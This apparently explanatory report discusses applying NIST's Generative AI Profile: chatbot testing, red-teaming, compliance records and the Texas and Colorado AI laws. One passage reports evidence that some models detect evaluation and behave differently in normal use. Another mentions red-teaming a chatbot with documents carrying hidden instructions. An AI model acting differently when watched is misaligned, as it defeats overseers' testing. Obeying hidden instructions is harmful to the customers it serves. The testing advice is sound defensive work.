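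It may also want a stricter limit for questions about cover, because a customer who wrongly believes they have flood cover could lose their home and be unable to pay for another, whereas a wrong phone number is a nuisance. Testing against the stricter limit would need a larger sample of those questions.

The calculation assumes that the specialists mark the answers correctly and that the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask. If the insurer's staff write all 800 questions in complete sentences but customers type half-sentences about a burst pipe, the 1.8% figure may not apply to those customers. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation (NIST AI 800-3), warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

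### Choosing the right kind of test

The Profile's advice on testing, in Appendix A, is mainly about the difference between test conditions and real use. NIST warns that existing tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for the setting in which people will use the system. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are especially likely to be a poor match, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer and people use the same model in very different settings.

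Passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not show that a model is valid or reliable in that profession. The insurer would learn something about its vendor's model from an insurance exam, but not whether the chatbot finds the right clause in the right customer's policy. NIST also cautions that jailbreaking tests may not systematically assess validity or reliability. They can show that someone can get around a chatbot's restrictions, but not how often it misinforms a customer who asks an ordinary question.

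NIST recommends adding what it calls structured public feedback. The term covers several methods, and the choice between them depends on what the organisation needs to find out:

- **Focus groups, small user studies and surveys** suit the early stages of development, when the design is still easy to change. The insurer could use them to learn what customers expect a chatbot to know and whether they would check its answers.
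- **Field tests** simulate the conditions in which people will use the system. With large groups of users, they can provide estimates of how likely a risk is in real interactions. This makes them the best basis for checking a limit such as the insurer's 2%.
- **Red-teaming** is for finding flaws and working out how they could occur. Red-teamers go looking for failures, so the share of their attempts that succeed is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

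An organisation that chooses red-teaming also has to decide who should do it. Experts are the natural choice when finding flaws takes specialist knowledge, as in medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. Members of the public bring a wider range of experience, and NIST says that red-teaming by the public can be more effective with large groups. Experts can also check or modify prompts that the public wrote, which helps when specialists are hard to recruit. AI systems can do some of the red-teaming too, which NIST says can be cheaper than using people alone. It adds that humans and AI may be better at exposing different types of harm.

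The insurer should have security specialists test the chatbot with uploaded documents that contain hidden instructions, because most customers would not know how to write them. A large and varied group of ordinary people is more likely to discover that the chatbot misunderstands regional words for parts of a house.

To help make the results trustworthy, NIST suggests that organisations verify that the people running these exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model (MS-1.3-003), document the instructions given to red-teamers (MS-2.8-002), and verify that the results are used in release decisions (MS-4.2-005). It also advises organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before acting on them. If members of the public take part, organisations should follow the rules for research on human subjects, with informed consent and payment.

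Even good testing before release misses some problems. Rao and colleagues point out that a model may give different responses to the same input, and that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. They also cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and may therefore behave differently in normal use. The insurer should therefore compare the error rate in its weekly samples with the rate it found before release. If the vendor replaces the model, the insurer needs to run the test again, because the 800 marked answers came from the old model.

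## Showing that the Profile was followed, and what that is worth

An organisation that claims to follow NIST AI 600-1 may have done a great deal or very little. The Profile has no pass mark or required minimum, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A company can make the claim whether it tested its chatbot against limits it had set in advance or copied some action IDs into a policy document and tested nothing.

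A useful claim to have followed the Profile is specific enough to check. For example, an organisation could state that it assessed version 3 of its customer chatbot for all twelve risks in the July 2024 text, judged four of them significant, carried out 30 of the actions and met the limits it had set. A reader could then ask for the record behind any part of that statement.

### What to ask for

The Profile doesn't prescribe a file of evidence. The records in this table would let an outsider judge most claims.

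| Record | What it should contain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, the model version and the edition of the Profile | The claim covers "our AI" in general |
| Risks | A judgement on each of the twelve, with reasons, including those set aside | Only the risks that the organisation treated appear |
| Actions | The IDs of the chosen actions, and reasons for rejecting others that looked relevant | The organisation offers a completion percentage instead |
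| Thresholds | The limits, who approved them and when | The limits have no date, or the date is later than the tests |
| Test results | The method, sample size, failures and resulting changes | The only result is the vendor's benchmark score |
| Owners | People or teams with the authority to delay or stop the system | The owner has to ask someone else before acting |
| Incidents | Failures after release, with dates and fixes | A heavily used system has an empty log |

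An empty incident log usually means that nobody is recording failures, because a busy generative system is very unlikely to have none.

A reader with little time can trace the system's most serious risk through the records, from the reasons for concern to the limit, the test and the decision to release. If the organisation can't produce those records, its records for other risks are unlikely to be better.

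Organisations have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Detailed red-teaming results could help an attacker, and incident records may contain customers' personal data. A buyer can ask to see this material under a confidentiality agreement, or ask for an independent assessor's summary. If the organisation refuses to show anything, its claim to have followed the Profile is worth little.

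### How a certifiable standard differs

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements rather than suggestions for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it runs its AI work. An outside certification body can audit the organisation against these requirements and issue a certificate. The organisation must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others. Users of the Profile could usefully write similar justifications for the actions they reject.

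The certificate shows that someone outside the organisation has examined its management system, not that a particular model works well. The insurer's vendor could hold a valid certificate while the chatbot misinforms customers about flood cover. A buyer should still ask for test results and check the scope of the certificate, which may cover only one part of the company.

An organisation can use both ISO/IEC 42001 and the Profile. ISO/IEC 42001 is better for showing outsiders that the organisation has a working management system, and the Profile has more detailed suggestions on the particular risks of generative AI.

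### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), passed as the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes a legal defence in which the NIST document named is the Profile. The defence is much narrower than a general safe harbour (a provision that protects an organisation from liability if it meets a stated condition), but some vendors present the Act as one for anyone who follows NIST's guidance. For example, Infonaligy's *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1* promises protection through a "NIST AI RMF safe harbor".

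Under section 552.105(e)(2), a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation of the Act through any of these:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes that a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming;
- following guidelines set by applicable state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework.

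Following the Profile is therefore not enough for a defence, because the defendant must also have discovered the violation. The Profile matters only if the defendant discovered it through internal review. A company that found it by red-teaming can use the defence without having followed the Profile. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy reads the provision the same way, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes it as protecting companies that discover potential violations "through their own efforts".

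The feedback route could make the Profile even less important. Read literally, "other person" might include a customer who complains. If a court accepted that reading, few defendants would have to prove they had complied with any framework.

The Act does not define substantial compliance, and the term is hard to apply to a document made up of suggestions. Since NIST leaves the choice of actions to each organisation, it would make more sense for a court to ask whether a company had assessed its risks, chosen suitable actions and carried them out than to count how many of the 212 actions it had completed. A count would penalise a small deployer for skipping actions meant for developers. It is also unclear whether the company must have complied when the violation happened, when it discovered the violation or when the state sued, but dated records would help in each case.

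#### What the defence covers

Most of the Act's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact on a protected group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A company also may not deploy a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The insurer would not breach the Act merely because its chatbot confabulated and gave a customer a wrong answer.

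The defence has limited value where a violation requires intent, because an organisation rarely needs an internal review to discover what it intended, though a large company might need one to find out that a single team had built something unlawful. The defence is more useful for the Act's disclosure duties, which do not depend on intent. For example, healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in relation to their care, and a hospital's internal review could well find a ward where staff had forgotten to do so.

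The Act also contains protections unrelated to the Profile. A defendant is not liable for another person's prohibited use of its system. The Act creates a rebuttable presumption that the defendant used reasonable care, and the state cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

#### Enforcement

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the Act in court, and private individuals cannot sue under it. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to open an online complaints page. After a complaint through that page, the attorney general may demand information including:

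- the system's purpose, intended use and deployment context;
- the types of data used to train it, and its inputs and outputs;
- the metrics used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations;
- monitoring and user safeguards after deployment.

An organisation with the records described above could answer most of these requests. The list does not mention the Profile, though the attorney general may request other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

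Before suing, the attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another, the state cannot sue. Many companies will find this simpler than proving that they complied with the Profile. A company that does not take these steps faces penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court finds curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it finds uncurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends it, state licensing agencies can add their own sanctions, including penalties of up to $100,000.

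No court appears to have ruled on the Profile defence by early December 2026. When the Act was new, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that nobody yet knew how the attorney general would interpret it. That office will soon pass to Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who won the November election, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that he and the incoming governor have both pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection.

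Texas can also pursue AI companies under other laws, where this defence does not apply. Kite (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* that Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws in October 2026. The claims rest on the state's deceptive trade practices law and a children's online safety law, according to *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter analysis that ChatGPT-6 wrote. If this is right, the Profile defence is irrelevant to the case.

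In a dispute over a company's safety claims, records of following the Profile could help or hurt the company. Test results might show that it had good grounds for those claims, or that it knew about a flaw and advertised the product as safe anyway.

#### If NIST changes the Profile

The defence depends on the most recent version of a document with a particular title. If NIST publishes its pending revision of the framework and then a new Profile under the same title, the new text will become the benchmark immediately, because the Act has no transition period. A company that had complied with the July 2024 text for years could then fall short of the benchmark until it met the new text.

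The effect of a withdrawal is harder to predict. The 2024 text would still be the latest version NIST had published, but a court might hesitate to rely on guidance NIST had abandoned. A new title, perhaps with "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", would raise the question of whether the new document was a version of the old one.

In each case a company could instead rely on "another" recognised framework. The AI RMF is an obvious candidate, and ISO/IEC 42001 probably qualifies too, although someone could argue that a management system standard is not a risk management framework. A company that wants to use the defence should keep a short document showing how its work also meets one of these. The Texas legislature could settle these questions in its next regular session, which starts in January 2027.

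### Colorado and the threat of federal pre-emption

Colorado law used to provide the other well-known legal reason to follow NIST. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 required deployers to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people. They could show that care through a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

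Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance.

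Colorado's legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. The legal news site LawFuel also lists programmes aligned with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 among the deletions. A consultant who still recommends NIST's framework as a defence under Colorado's AI law is relying on repealed provisions. The framework may still help a company organise the documentation the new law requires.

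Federal law could eventually override the Texas defence along with the rest of the Texas Act. President Trump has pressed states not to regulate AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had stalled on federal regulation as of June 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*). A bipartisan draft bill from that month would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July the administration singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in a proposal, though the state had already repealed the ban (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

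None of this had displaced the Texas Act by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. In a signing statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor wrote that he would instruct agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement on AI.

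If Congress did bar Texas from enforcing the Act, companies would lose the defence but would also no longer need it.

### Banks and government buyers

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use AI. The framework's executive summary and its outline of six "pillars" mention neither NIST nor the Profile, so following the Profile may not satisfy an examiner.

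The OCC's framework does not create enforceable standards or new regulatory expectations either, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it indicates what examiners may consider, including a system's permitted uses, owners, test results, performance thresholds and incidents. A bank that has used the Profile properly will already have records of many of these.

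The OCC says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and that banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank could therefore include a limit on a chatbot's false answers in its existing operational or compliance risk limits, instead of building a separate system around the Profile's twelve headings.

Buyers can give the Profile legal force through contracts. Although NIST's guidance is voluntary, a government agency or company could require a supplier to carry out named actions and hand over the results. Bidders should check the wording of each solicitation, because a clause that requires only "alignment with NIST AI 600-1" will lead to arguments. Both sides can enforce a clause that names the system, the tests and the acceptable results.

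### How useful the Profile is

Helen Toner's comment on the drafts, that their value lay in a shared vocabulary, is a good argument for the Profile. A hospital and its supplier can both call a false summary a confabulation and look up the same list of actions. But they may still measure it differently, so they also need to agree on a scoring method. The supplier might count only summaries that are wholly invented, while the hospital counts any detail that the patient's record does not support.

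The Profile also fits into risk programmes that organisations already have, which is the approach the OCC takes with banks. This avoids duplicate work, but makes it easy for an organisation to simply relabel its old policies. One way to check for this is to ask what the organisation started doing after reading the Profile.

The Profile's length is a serious problem for small firms. Even if a small deployer needs only a dozen of the 212 actions, choosing the right dozen takes expertise that small firms often lack, and NIST's unreliable tags make it harder. The Texas Act makes no allowance for a company's size in the Profile defence, so a small firm that wants to use the defence may need outside help.

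NIST could have helped by setting priorities, for instance by keeping the draft's "foundational" actions in some form. One objection is that priorities depend on the system. For example, information security, which Davis Wright Tremaine left out of its leading risks, matters a great deal for an agent with access to company files. But NIST could still have recommended a few steps for everyone, such as naming an owner and setting limits before testing.

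The Profile's lack of numerical thresholds is easier to defend. An error rate that is harmless in a recipe app could be disastrous in a hospital, so any single figure would be too strict for some users and too lax for others. But without set figures, two organisations can both claim to follow the Profile while accepting very different levels of risk, so a reader needs to see the thresholds each one used.

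The Profile is weakest on agents and the most capable models. An organisation can add misalignment and unintended actions to its own list of risks, but its claim to follow the Profile is then no evidence of how well it handled them. The OCC's framework is more helpful here because it suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the power handed over to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. By that measure, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

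### Adoption and results

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many organisations use the Profile. Surveys about the AI RMF cannot provide them, because a company can use the framework without reading the Profile. Asking companies only whether they "use" or "align with" NIST AI 600-1 would also reveal little. It would be more useful to ask which of the Profile's actions they had carried out in the past year, and for which system.

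No published study appears to have tested whether following the Profile reduces harm. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as following it. Organisations that choose to use voluntary guidance are probably already more careful than others, so a lower rate of harm among them might have little to do with the Profile. They may also monitor their systems more closely and so record more incidents, which would make them look worse than organisations that do not check.

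Studying one of the Profile's actions at a time would be more practical. A company could randomly choose some teams to check the sources in a model's answers before using the answers, then have independent reviewers count the errors in every team's work. The result would apply only to source-checking in that company, but it would be better evidence than a count of completed actions.
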